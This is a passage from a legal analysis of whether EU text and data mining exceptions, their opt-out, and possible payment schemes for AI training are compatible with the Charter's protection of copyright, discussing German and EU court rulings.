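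The 1965 recording is a much harder case. Its owner would lose only six years of income, but those years are all that remains of the right. That looks like deprivation, for which Article 17(1) requires fair compensation.

The German Constitutional Court faced almost the same problem in 1971. A reform had changed how the duration of performers' rights was calculated and applied the new method to old performances, which shortened some rights and ended others. Husovec explains that the judges gave the legislature wide freedom to reshape existing rights, without forcing it to choose between preserving them and paying for expropriation. But the main argument for applying the reform to old performances was legal certainty. The judges did not think this justified taking rights without compensation, so they struck down the change for existing performances. Access to old music is a more substantial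 reason than legal certainty, though it might not be enough where the right ends immediately.

Paying compensation is difficult because, as Husovec points out, many people hold rights with little commercial value, and a compensation scheme would give all of them a reason to claim. He thinks substitute protection, such as a weaker right in place of the old one, might also count as compensation.

The legislature could avoid all this by applying the sixty-year term only to recordings released from 2030 onwards. That would be the safest version under the Charter, but it would not affect access to music until 2091.

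### Justifying limits or balancing rights

The Court of Justice often describes its task as finding a "fair balance" between copyright and other rights. Peukert thinks this is a mistake, because it treats them all as the same kind of right. People could speak, paint and trade before any state existed, and fundamental rights protect these activities from the state. But property in a song exists only because a legislature created it. Everybody is free to use the song until a statute creates an exclusive right in it, so the legislature has to justify taking that freedom away. Once the right exists, the legislature has to justify removing it. In each case, the existing position stands unless there are lawful, legitimate and proportionate reasons to change it.

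Peukert objects that balancing has no such starting rule, so nobody can predict the result or say why one side won. A court that simply weighed listeners against producers would ask much the same question about every recording. On his approach, the EU must justify the cut to the producer of a recording from 2000, but it need not justify the cut for recordings not yet made. If it later wanted to extend the term to eighty years, it would have to justify that to the public. Similarly, a new exception for AI training would need a justification that authors could accept as proportionate, while a new exclusive right over training would need one addressed to developers.

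Christophe Geiger restated the case for balancing in a 2021 review of Husovec's article for the online journal Jotwell. He reads the article as supporting the view that legislatures and courts must set the level of protection by balancing intellectual property against competing rights and the public interest. The wording of Article 52(1) of the Charter helps his case somewhat. It allows limits that protect the rights and freedoms of others, without ranking those rights, and a judge can hardly tell whether such a limit is reasonable without comparing the right it restricts with the right it protects. Even Peukert allows judges to weigh all the interests at the last step, with the starting rule to settle close cases, and he concedes that his method will not always change the outcome.

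The remaining disagreement is about who has to make the argument. I think Peukert's position is stronger, since an unexplained balance is hard to criticise or appeal. The Court came close to his method in *DADA Music*, where it went through the conditions of Article 52(1) in order and mentioned a fair balance only when assessing whether the burden was reasonable.

Peukert also argues that only the legislature can create exclusive rights that bind everyone, because only elected representatives can consent to them on the public's behalf. He concludes that the legislature should also decide how far those rights reach, and that courts should apply its rules without extending the rights or their exceptions. If a statute cannot be reconciled with a fundamental right, in his view, judges should say so openly, refuse to apply the conflicting part and let the legislature repair it. He objects to judges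 writing the solution themselves, as the Austrian Supreme Court did when it allowed people to republish newspaper articles about themselves under a free-speech exception that was not in any statute.

This works well if legislatures revisit their choices, and Husovec gives reasons to doubt that they do. The Commission's second evaluation of the database right, in 2018, found no proven effect on the production of databases, but the Commission kept the right because it had done no clear harm. Part of the problem is that the EU created the right by directive. If the EU repealed the directive, the national statutes that implemented it would stay in force and could start to diverge. To prevent that, the EU would also have to forbid the national versions, which in Husovec's view requires evidence that the right is harmful and not merely useless. He therefore recommends creating any untested right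 by regulation, because repealing a regulation ends the right in every member state.

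## The text and data mining exceptions and the opt-out

The CDSM Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research institutions mine any work they can lawfully read. Article 4 lets anyone, including AI companies, mine works unless the rightholder has objected. For both exceptions, the directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

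### Who may mine, and on what terms

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Which works | Works to which the institution has lawful access | Lawfully accessible works |
| How long copies may last | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results, under appropriate security | As long as the mining needs them |
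| Can the rightholder refuse? | No | Yes, by expressly reserving the use |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |

A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It may work with companies, but it cannot rely on Article 3 if a company controls it and gets privileged access to its results. If a university department trains a language model on the journals in its library, the publisher cannot object, even if the library's subscription contract forbids mining. The same ban would bind a start-up with the same subscription.

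Lawful access includes subscriptions, open licences and pages that anybody can read for free. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under Advocate General Szpunar's reading of this condition, AI developers may not circumvent technical protection or collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books). A harder case is a chapter of a novel that a fan posts without permission on an ordinary discussion forum, which is itself lawful and open to everyone. The word "obviously" suggests that a developer need not investigate every such page.

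The limit on storage is also loose, because a company that trains a new model every few months could argue that it always needs its dataset for mining. But neither exception allows a developer to publish the dataset, because they cover copying but not making works available to the public.

Under Article 4(3), rightholders who want to opt out must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website they may fetch and can bar a particular crawler from the whole site. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as suitable, along with Google-Extended, a name that publishers can add to the file to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. He thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

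### How the opt-out entered the directive

The European Commission's original proposal of September 2016 contained only the research exception. The Commission had considered letting any business with lawful access mine works for scientific research, but chose the narrower version. It did mention the Charter, and in the memorandum accompanying the proposal it acknowledged that new exceptions would somewhat reduce rightholders' monopoly, which it justified by other public interests.

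The general exception came from the Council and Parliament. In May 2018 the Council added a clause that allowed, but did not oblige, member states to let anyone mine text and data unless the rightholder had reserved the use. Parliament adopted a similar clause that September. In the final negotiations in February 2019, the two institutions made the exception compulsory for member states and kept the opt-out. Neither institution had adopted a position in favour of general mining without an opt-out.

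The directive's preamble justifies Article 4 by the need for legal certainty and private-sector innovation. It mentions the Charter only in general terms, stating that the directive as a whole respects fundamental rights. It describes the exceptions as a fair balance between rightholders and users. Nothing in the preamble suggests that the legislators thought Article 17(2) of the Charter obliged them to let rightholders refuse.

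Article 3 suggests that the legislators did not think every lawful mining exception had to let authors refuse. It gives authors neither a veto nor payment, because the legislators expected mining by research institutions to cause authors only minimal harm. They may still have thought that a much wider exception, open to any company, needed a veto to be proportionate. The history is equally consistent with a political bargain in which publishers accepted commercial mining in return for a veto.

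### Whether training is mining

The legislators who adopted the exceptions in 2019 were not thinking of chatbots. Stober and Dornis emphasize this when they argue that generative training falls outside the exceptions. In their view, mining extracts the information that works contain, for example by searching medical papers for links between a drug and a side effect. Generative training, they argue, also captures how authors express themselves, and the resulting model can then produce competing works.

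The definition of text and data mining is broad, which makes it difficult to exclude the training of language models. It covers any analytical technique, and its list of patterns, trends and correlations is explicitly not exhaustive. A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which others, and it is hard to describe that without the words "pattern" or "correlation". It also cannot matter that the patterns concern expression. A linguist who counts how often German novelists use the subjunctive is surely mining their books, although she is interested only in how they write.

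Stober and Dornis have a better argument from purpose. The linguist wants to learn about novels, whereas a chatbot company wants a machine that writes. If "in order to generate information" means that somebody must learn something, the company's case is weaker. But businesses mine data for practical ends, such as detecting fraud, without anybody reading the patterns. The directive's preamble also mentions developing new applications and technologies as one use of mining.

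Later legislation supports the broad reading. The AI Act's duty to respect publishers' refusals refers to Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive and would make little sense if training were not mining. Axel Voss, the German member who steered the CDSM Directive through Parliament, criticised this link in a 2025 draft report. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* quotes his view that the link "fails to provide an appropriate and proportionate solution". His objection is to the policy and is consistent with the view that the AI Act assumes the exception applies.

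Most courts and commentators that have addressed the question lean the same way. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, which Google funded, Bonadio (2026) goes further than most and argues that training is not reproduction at all, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. He would welcome more evidence about the technical steps, though. If training does involve temporary copies, he thinks Article 4 allows them unless the rightholder has validly opted out.

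If Stober and Dornis are right, most commercial training in the EU needs a licence, and the question of whether Article 4 limits Article 17(2) too severely for AI does not arise. If they are wrong, the exception has a much greater economic effect than its drafters expected, which makes it harder to justify.

### The photograph in Hamburg and the lyrics in Munich

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sold pictures through an agency whose website terms prohibited automated downloading. In 2021 LAION was building a public dataset of nearly six billion links to online images with captions, which developers could use to train image models. Its software downloaded a watermarked preview of one of Kneschke's photographs, checked that the picture matched its caption, and added the link to the dataset. Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

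The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the German version of Article 3. It accepted that building a dataset is scientific research if people can later use the dataset to gain knowledge, and LAION gave its dataset away. The judges did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation under Article 4, but they were inclined to think they were, since modern software can interpret ordinary language.

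In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION, but it took a stricter view of the opt-out. It held that both exceptions covered the download. The agency's terms did not prevent them from applying, because Kneschke had not shown that the software available in 2021 could recognise a refusal written in ordinary prose. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

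Under this approach, the same sentence on a website may have been an invalid reservation in 2021 but a valid one today. Rightholders therefore cannot know which wording a court will accept for a particular year.

A court can reject a machine-readable reservation too. In 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected one by news publishers because their robots.txt file blocked several AI crawlers by name but did not name the crawler of the company they were suing. Mondaq's article compares this ruling with the first Hamburg one and distinguishes between law as a declaration to people and law as a protocol for machines. Article 4(3) gives some support to both views, as it requires an express reservation and mentions machine-readable means only as an example.

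GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was reproduction, and that the mining exceptions did not cover it. The court reasoned that copying a text into a training dataset serves analysis, but storing it in the model so that users can retrieve it does not, and damages the author's ability to sell the work.

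In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Open Future disagrees with commentators who treat the judgment as a defeat for the exceptions. It reads the court as confirming that the exceptions cover training that does not lead to memorisation. That is probably right as a matter of law, but developers cannot be sure in advance which texts a model will memorise, so they learn only afterwards whether the exceptions covered everything they did.

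The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes one solution, which is to combine the mining exceptions with the exception for incidental inclusion. That exception protects, for example, a film-maker who happens to catch a painting in the background of a scene. Applying it to a model that reproduces most of a song is a stretch, and the Munich judges rejected a similar defence.

The judgment came from a court of first instance, and OpenAI could appeal. The same chamber has since ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that this judgment builds on the reasoning in the OpenAI case and that Suno can appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal.

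The Hamburg and Munich rulings are compatible because the Hamburg court considered copying done before training, while the Munich court considered copies that can remain in a model after training. Neither court decided whether Article 4 would comply with Article 17(2) if it allowed training on works whose authors had no realistic way to object.

### Like Company v Google

Rijo reports that Like Company's claim against Google covers 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024, during which Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini.

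The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions:

1. Does a chatbot make a press article available to the public if its answer is partly identical to the article?
2. Does training a language model involve reproduction?
3. If so, does Article 4 of the CDSM Directive allow it?
4. Is the provider responsible when a user's prompt leads the chatbot to reproduce an article?

The judges heard the case for six hours and expected an opinion on 3 September, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026). Szpunar delivered the opinion two months later.

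Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical partly because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If so, a publisher that wants to stop training has to rely on copyright, either its own or its journalists'.

One difficulty for Szpunar's reading is that Article 4 lists the press publishers' right among the rights to which the mining exception applies. The legislature must have thought that mining could sometimes infringe that right. Szpunar's reading is consistent with this if training is not an online use but some other mining is, for instance when a news-monitoring service scans articles and reports on them to clients.

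He still considered the third question, and concluded from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that the exception generally covers training, provided that access to the works is lawful and the rightholder has not opted out. He then asked whether the three-step test required a narrower interpretation.

### The three-step test applied to training

The three-step test comes from the Berne Convention, and the InfoSoc Directive contains an EU version of it. Article 7(2) of the CDSM Directive extends it to the mining exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer's article on the exceptions calls the test a "backdoor" through which a court could exclude generative training from the exceptions even if training counts as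 mining.

To be a special case, an exception needs a defined and limited scope. Article 4 may seem too broad to qualify, because it covers every kind of work, every user and every commercial purpose. Its defenders can answer that it permits copying only for automated analysis, and not for printing books or streaming films. Szpunar concluded that the exception satisfies the special-case condition.

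The condition on normal exploitation protects the ways rightholders usually earn money from a work. A World Trade Organization panel, interpreting the same words in 2000, asked whether the exempt use competes economically with those sources of income. Free training on a novel does not replace sales to readers, but it may replace the sale of a licence to an AI company. As Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists. If selling such licences is now normal, free training appears to conflict with normal exploitation. But this argument is partly circular, because companies pay for licences partly out of fear that the law requires them. The existence of the market therefore cannot settle what the law requires.

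Some of the test's proponents rely on a different harm. A model trained on thousands of romance novels may fill online shops with cheap new ones, even if it never copies a sentence. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that this market dilution belongs under normal exploitation, because that condition has always concerned economic competition. Szpunar takes the more traditional view that copyright does not protect authors against competition as such. A human novelist may also learn from romance novels and flood the market. The analogy is weaker at scale, since no human can write ten thousand books a year, but the test's wording does not make scale decisive.

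Szpunar found no conflict with normal exploitation. The opt-out strongly supports his conclusion, because authors who want to sell training licences can reserve their rights and then negotiate.

The last condition allows harm to rightholders if it is not unreasonable. Szpunar concedes that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but thinks that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. A developer that trains on billions of web pages would have to find the rightholder of each one, and most would be owed very little. He mentions that a tariff may be preferable to individual bargaining where such costs are high. That raises the separate question of whether payment could replace consent. He finds that the prejudice is not unreasonable, so the test does not change his reading of Article 4.

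Schrepel, who writes on competition law, doubts the evidence behind the economic parts of the opinion. He counted 34 claims about the market; 18 have no citation, and only one of the rest cites a figure. He does not think this makes the claims wrong, and several are standard. But these conditions largely concern what happens to rightholders' income. If the Court of Justice considers the conditions in a future case, it will need better evidence of what authors lose.

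An exception could fail the three-step test without breaching the Charter, since the test is a rule of treaty law and ordinary EU law. But a court would probably consider much the same facts in applying the test as in deciding whether Article 4 is proportionate under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

### What the opt-out does under the Charter

Normally, anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask the author's permission. Article 4 reverses this for text and data mining, so an author who does nothing cannot prevent it. Because the author can still opt out, the exception is much easier to justify as proportionate. A judge will find the burden on an author modest if she could have prevented the use with one line in a file, assuming she knew about this option and controlled the file.

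The Court of Justice considered an opt-out scheme for France's out-of-print books in *Soulier and Doke* (2016). A collecting society could license digital editions unless the author objected within six months of the book's appearance in a public database. The Court accepted that authors can consent implicitly, but only if each author actually knows about the planned use and how to stop it. France had not ensured this.

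The standard in *Soulier* probably does not apply to Article 4, because the French scheme presumed the author's consent, whereas Article 4 is an exception that makes consent unnecessary. If it did apply, Article 4 would fail, because nobody tells a blogger that an AI company is about to copy her posts. The Court's practical point is still relevant to proportionality, because a right to object is of little use to an author who does not know about it.

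Some critics also call the opt-out a formality, which the Berne Convention prohibits as a condition for enjoying or exercising copyright. The usual answer is that authors who don't opt out lose control over only one kind of use, and still have their copyright and can sue anyone who republishes the work. This answer is fair as long as mining remains a minor use of a work, but less convincing if training becomes a main source of authors' income.

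In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but dislikes calling it a balance. Easier access to data reduces the direct benefits to its owners, so in his view legislators have to choose how much of one to give up for the other. He adds that copyright still applies to a model's output, where it may protect creators better than control over training would. This is true of an illustrator whose drawing reappears in an answer, but not of one who loses clients to imitations of her style.

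### How well the opt-out works

Website owners are using the opt-out. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to common training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt restrictions had spread to at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, one of those datasets, and to at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted 45 per cent of C4. Many sites that rely on their terms of use will not have validly opted out if judges ignore reservations in ordinary prose, as the Hamburg appeal court did for copying done in 2021.

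These figures show how many sites refuse, but not how many developers comply. A publisher can see from its server logs that a crawler ignored robots.txt, but not whether its articles ended up in a model, perhaps through someone else's copy. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar's answer to this is the training-content summary under the AI Act. A summary can reveal that a developer used a particular website, but an individual author will struggle to find her own work in it.

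Robots.txt also belongs to the website's owner, who is often not the author. A novelist can ask her publisher to block crawlers, but she cannot change the file on a newspaper's site that prints an extract or on a forum where readers quote her. Kneschke, for example, had no control over how his agency prohibited bots, and the prohibition failed in court. The scholarship on market dilution raises similar objections, citing the technical burden on individual authors and the opt-out's inability to reach works already in training sets.

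Timing may be the hardest problem to fix. An author who reserves her rights today can stop future copying, but models already trained on her books remain in use. Article 4 does not require developers to retrain them, and a reservation made after lawful mining would probably not make the earlier copying unlawful.

Standards for opting out are improving. Szpunar and Biga both want uniform machine-readable signals, and in November 2026 Cornelißen reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a joint robots.txt signal against AI training. A single line that several big companies honour would be better than naming each crawler separately, but it would not bind other companies and does not cover retrieval. Schrepel points out that refusing retrieval can harm publishers. Szpunar recognised that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that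 blocks them may lose its place in search results.

How much these defects matter constitutionally depends on the rightholder. A large publisher with lawyers and its own website can refuse training and sell licences, so Article 4 barely limits its right. For a freelance illustrator whose work appears mostly on other people's sites, the exception works almost as if it had no opt-out. The Charter protects both. If the illustrator challenged Article 4, judges would have to ask whether the EU may let companies train on her work without payment or a workable way for her to refuse.

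## Whether the EU could allow training without consent or payment

If the EU legislature removed only the opt-out from Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, any company could train on any lawfully accessible work without asking or paying. This would barely affect the freelance illustrator, who already has no workable way to refuse. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers and sells training licences would lose both its power to refuse and its licence fees. Japan has a similarly broad exception. Szpunar defended Article 4 with its opt-out in place, so his opinion leaves open whether the EU could adopt one too.

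An author who wanted the Court of Justice to strike down the new law could argue:

1. Training on a work involves copying it, which the reproduction right covers.
2. Article 17(2) of the Charter protects that right.
3. Deleting the opt-out limits the right.
4. The limit violates the essence of the right, or is at least disproportionate, because authors lose both control over the use and the income from it.

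If all of this is correct, the law fails the Article 52(1) test. This conclusion depends mostly on the claim that the loss of income is disproportionate.

### Copying, property and the lost veto

In *Readjusting the EU's Regulation of Text and Data Mining*, Manteghi (2025), like Szpunar, treats copying as a necessary part of the process. Bonadio disagrees, but a better objection does not depend on the technology. The reproduction right covers temporary copies only because a directive includes them. The legislature could amend the directive so that copying for machine analysis no longer counts as reproduction, which would leave no exception for authors to challenge.

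A court should not let the EU avoid Charter review by redefining copyright to exclude training copies of works that already exist. Authors can forbid these copies today by opting out, and the new definition would take that power away just as an exception would. The Charter would protect very little if legislators could avoid review by redefining rights.

The EU has more freedom with works that nobody has written yet, for the same reason as with recordings that nobody has made yet. It could probably allow training without consent or payment on everything published from 2030 onwards and keep the opt-out for older works. Developers would gain little at first, but the exception would soon cover most of the news they want, since news is useful mainly when it is recent.

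Authors would need a different reading of the Charter to challenge this version, such as the one Geiger (2024) proposes in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI*. He argues that human rights include an unwritten right of creators to be paid when others exploit their work commercially, and that legislators must put it into effect. He reads Article 17(2) together with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protect the interests of human authors. If he is right, the date of a work makes no difference. The Court of Justice has not adopted this reading.

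Deleting the opt-out would take something even from authors who have never used it, though a defender of the law could argue otherwise. These authors can still opt out later, and not having opted out does not mean they consent. Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them, but Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected this argument.

The opt-out's monetary value is harder to estimate. Szpunar assumes that publishers can refuse and then bargain, but Schrepel points out that no competition authority has found that they can. If publishers have no bargaining power, removing the opt-out would cost them little income. The new law would then be easier to defend, but only because the current one protects publishers less than it appears to.

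### Control and income

The claim about essence is weak. Without the opt-out, a novelist could still sell her book, license a translation or a film, and sue anyone who republished it. Even if the Court recognised a core that no law may limit, she would still have most of what copyright gives her. The claim could become stronger if selling books stopped being a real source of income and training licences became the main one.

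Proportionality is a better ground. The law would have a legitimate aim, a competitive AI industry. Biga thinks an unrestricted mining exception could add more to GDP than the opt-out does, and that countries with tight restrictions lose the chance to build models suited to their own languages and cultures. Meta funded his work, but a legislature could reasonably share the concern, since a model trained on little Estonian text will probably write poor Estonian.

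An author would reply that the EU already has a milder measure, which lets developers train on works unless the rightsholder has opted out. The legislature would then have to explain why that is not enough. It could point to the spread of opt-outs among the best sources of text, or to the cost of checking billions of pages for them. The Court of Justice usually defers to the legislature on such economic judgments, so the author would probably lose on this point unless the legislature had no evidence at all.

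The remaining issue is the burden on authors. Losing control of their works is unlikely to be enough on its own to rule out such a law, because many copyright exceptions already take that control away. Authors cannot veto a critic's quotation, and a publisher cannot stop a university from mining its journals. The copyright policy site Infojustice summarises a talk in which Geiger said that human rights call for securing authors' interests, but not necessarily through exclusive rights.

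One recent opinion seems to give more weight to rightholders' control over their work. The Court of Justice press release *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his advice that a press publisher "must remain able to refuse the use of its publication". But he was assessing a Belgian law against an exclusive right that an EU directive created. The EU legislature can amend its own directive, so his advice does not show that the Charter guarantees a veto.

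The loss of income is a harder question. Some copyright exceptions, such as quotation and parody, require no payment, so the Charter cannot require payment for every exception. But a critic copies only what she needs to make her point, while a company training a model copies whole works to build a product. Defenders of free training would answer that most works would earn almost nothing from training licences, and that Article 17 does not protect fees an author only hopes to collect. That is a fair answer for a blogger, but not for a newspaper that already sells training licences, because its customers would have no reason to renew them if training were free.

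So a court would have to decide whether a legislature may remove a real source of income on the ground that most rightholders would lose very little. EU case law is unclear on this point.

### The German property cases

In its schoolbook ruling of July 1971, the German Constitutional Court allowed the legislature to let school and church collections include works without their authors' consent, but not without payment. The judges required a particularly strong public interest for removing payment as well. Publishers sold school readers and paid the printers, so only the authors were expected to contribute for free.

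On the same day, the court upheld a rule that let schools record educational broadcasts and play them in class without paying. The schools had to erase the recordings by the end of the school year, and authors could already charge the broadcaster. In 1978 the court considered a rule that allowed music to be performed in church without payment, and held that composers were entitled to be paid. The court therefore accepts some unpaid uses, but it looks at how much the author loses and whether she has already earned something from the same use.

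Peukert quotes a 2010 decision in which the court described two basic elements of copyright as constitutional property. The law must in principle allocate "the proceeds of creative activity to the author", and authors must be free to dispose of their rights. The same decisions say that the legislature has a "relatively wide" margin and that authors need not control "every conceivable possibility of exploitation". An AI company could argue that training is a use that authors need not control.

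Peukert's remark that he knew of no judgment finding protection below the constitutional minimum is consistent with the schoolbook ruling, because he was writing about the minimum that a copyright system as a whole must provide. The German judges asked whether one particular unpaid use was justified, not whether authors could live on the rest of their copyright. An author who challenged free training would raise the same question.

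A company that sells access to a chatbot looks more like the publisher of the school reader than like the school with its tape recorder, because it pays for chips, electricity and engineers but would get the text for free under the imagined law. However, the publisher printed the poem for pupils to read, whereas a model that works as intended never shows the poem to its users. The poet therefore loses a fee for analysis of her work rather than for its publication, which is probably a smaller loss. This difference disappears if the model has memorised the poem and reproduces it on request.

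The German cases do not bind the Court of Justice. The Charter requires judges to interpret rights in harmony with the constitutional traditions common to the member states, but one country's case law is not a common tradition, and the French and Spanish cases that Sganga describes differ in their approaches. A German author could not easily rely on the German constitution either, because since 2019 the German Constitutional Court has applied the Charter instead of the German constitution where EU law is fully uniform, as it probably would be under a compulsory EU exception.

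The reasoning may still persuade the Court of Justice. Article 17(1) of the Charter promises compensation only when the state deprives someone of property, so a company would argue that a mere limit on copyright requires no payment. But the German judges required payment without treating the schoolbook exception as expropriation. They reasoned that payment helped make the limit proportionate, and the Article 52(1) test leaves room for the same step. In *DADA Music*, the Court of Justice similarly considered whether producers' remaining fees reflected the music's economic value. However, a directive already guaranteed those producers fair payment, so the case does not establish that the Charter requires it.

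### The argument for a right to train

AI developers and their users can rely on the Charter too, through freedom of expression in Article 11 and through Article 13, which says "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint". Geiger derives a right to train AI systems from these freedoms and their international counterparts. He argues that generative AI lets people explore new forms of artistic expression and can lead to advances in science and the arts, and that the freedoms must also cover training because nobody can build these systems without training them on large numbers of works. He thinks the claim is stronger when the training is for research.

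The argument has some force because copyright itself restricts what people may do with texts. Manteghi asks whether the EU's text and data mining rules take enough account of the freedoms of research and information, and concludes that they need readjusting. If a historian may read ten thousand letters and write about what they have in common, it is hard to see why the law should stop her from having a computer read them.

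But the right Geiger describes belongs to human beings. He says that a model has no freedom of expression, and that a flourishing AI industry matters only as a means to human creativity. He also does not think that fundamental rights protect a company's wish to recoup its investment in AI. The freedom at stake is therefore mainly that of the model's users, and a model trained on licensed works might serve them equally well.

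A freedom to do something does not include a right to free materials. Newspapers have freedom of expression, for example, but still pay their photographers. Geiger accepts this for commercial training. He thinks authors are entitled to fair payment unless a competing human right justifies the use, as it may for speech on matters of public interest. He argues that in less clear cases, payment makes the use easier to justify because it reduces the conflict with the author's property. So the leading argument for a right to train does not support free training for every commercial purpose.

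Geiger argues that authors' moral interests also limit what the EU could allow. In his view, an author's claim to keep her work out of a model grows stronger as the claim to train that model grows weaker. His example is a system trained to produce racist material. A Holocaust survivor whose memoir helped to train it would have a serious objection even if the developer paid her. Article 17(2) does not mention moral interests, but Geiger finds support for them in the rights to privacy and personal integrity and in the freedom not to express oneself. An exception that covered training for any purpose and allowed no opt-out would leave the survivor without a remedy in copyright law.

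Articles 11 and 13 would help the EU defend a training exception, but they probably do not oblige it to let a chatbot company train for free. They give the legislature a reason beyond economic growth to limit copyright, which matters when a court weighs the burden on authors.

### Three imagined laws

The first law is Article 4 without its opt-out, covering old and new works and every commercial purpose. It is the easiest to challenge, because the newspaper would lose both control and income while the company that profits would pay nothing. The three-step test would still apply, and removing the opt-out would remove much of Szpunar's reason for thinking that Article 4 passes it.

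The Court of Justice might still avoid striking down the law. It could interpret the exception narrowly, for example by holding that it does not cover models that memorise works, and leave the rest in force. It might also accept that the losses were small if the European Commission had measured them carefully. But if the legislature had assumed without evidence that authors lose nothing, it would struggle to answer the newspaper. The law would be much safer from challenge if the EU limited it to future works or provided payment.

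The second law removes the opt-out only for non-commercial or open models. It would probably be valid for non-commercial models, such as one that a volunteer group trains to preserve a minority language. Articles 11 and 13 give good support for exempting these models. Their developers earn nothing from the works, and authors lose little if the model's licence also forbids commercial use. Article 3 of the CDSM Directive already lets university researchers train on works regardless of opt-outs, so the law would mostly extend this freedom to people outside research institutions.

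A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights so that others can download and run it. This helps researchers inspect the model but does not reduce the effect on authors. If anyone may use the weights commercially, a company can build a paid writing service on them, and the novelist faces the same competition as from a closed model. A large company could also release a model for free and make money from related advertising or cloud computing.

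The legislature could deal with this by requiring anyone who earns money from an open model to obtain the rights that its developer did not need. Enforcement would be difficult because downloaded weights are easy to copy and modify. Without such a requirement, a court would have good reason to treat the exemption for open models like the first law. The legislature would also need something like Article 3's safeguard against company control, to prevent a company from funding a non-profit to train a model and then taking the model over.

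The third law also removes the opt-out, but its exception does not cover outputs that compete with the source. The law's effect depends on what "compete" means. If it covers any output that serves the same market as a training work, a general chatbot competes with a large share of the works it learned from, because it can write romance novels, recipes and news reports. Chatbot developers would lose the exception, and only specialised systems, such as fraud detectors, would clearly keep it. Authors would be well protected, but the law would do almost nothing for the companies it was meant to help. It would also protect authors against competition as such, which Szpunar thinks copyright does not do.

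A narrower version would exclude only outputs that replace a particular work, such as a summary that follows an article so closely that nobody needs to read the original. Szpunar proposed a similar test for chatbots that retrieve press articles. Developers could train freely, and providers would be liable if the model's answers substituted for the works. Nobody can know in advance everything a model will produce, so the law should impose liability for the output rather than make the training unlawful in retrospect. Otherwise the law might not be clear enough to satisfy the Charter.

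This narrower version has a reasonable chance of surviving. Authors would lose their veto and training fees, but they would keep the income from people who want to read, hear or look at the work itself. German judges would probably still ask why authors should receive nothing for the training. The legislature could answer that authors need not control every use, and that this law protects the market that matters most to them.

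The illustrator would get little from it, because imitations of her style do not replace any particular drawing.

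## Whether payment could replace consent

If the EU deleted the opt-out in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive but made AI companies pay for training, an illustrator whose drawings appear mostly on other people's websites would start to receive money. A newspaper that sells training licences would lose its power to refuse, and a statutory payment would replace its negotiated fees. Whether the Charter allows this change depends on how far money can make up for lost control.

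### Three ways to make AI companies pay

Under an exclusive right with licensing, a company may train on a work only if the rightholder agrees, at a price they negotiate. Rightholders who have validly opted out under Article 4 are already in this position. The law can help them, for instance by obliging companies to negotiate, and authors can license together through a collecting society, but any rightholder can still refuse an offer.

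An exception with compulsory payment lets a company train AI on protected works without asking and gives rightholders a remuneration right, which entitles them to payment but not to refuse the use. EU law already treats private copying this way. Member states may let people copy a record for their own use even if the musician objects, but must then ensure that rightholders get fair compensation, which many states collect through a charge on phones and blank discs.

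A general levy charges AI providers a share of their revenue, whether or not they copied any particular work. By itself it does not affect rightholders' power to refuse, so a legislature could add it to a strict consent rule, to the present opt-out or to a free exception. Because payment does not depend on use, an author might receive money even if no company ever trained on her books.

| Design | Can the rightholder refuse? | What triggers payment? | Who sets the price? |
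|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right with licensing | Yes | An agreement | The parties |
| Exception with compulsory payment | No | Use of the work | The law, a regulator or a collecting society's tariff |
| General levy | Depends on the training rule that accompanies it | The provider's business in the EU | The law |

### What member states may do

Under France's scheme for out-of-print books, the collecting society had to pay authors at least as much as it paid publishers. The Court of Justice still rejected the scheme in *Soulier and Doke* (2016), and the payment played no part in its reasoning. The Court called authors' rights "preventive in nature", because anyone who wants to copy a work needs the author's consent first. It thought consent was especially hard to presume for "forgotten" books, whose authors might not want them back on sale.

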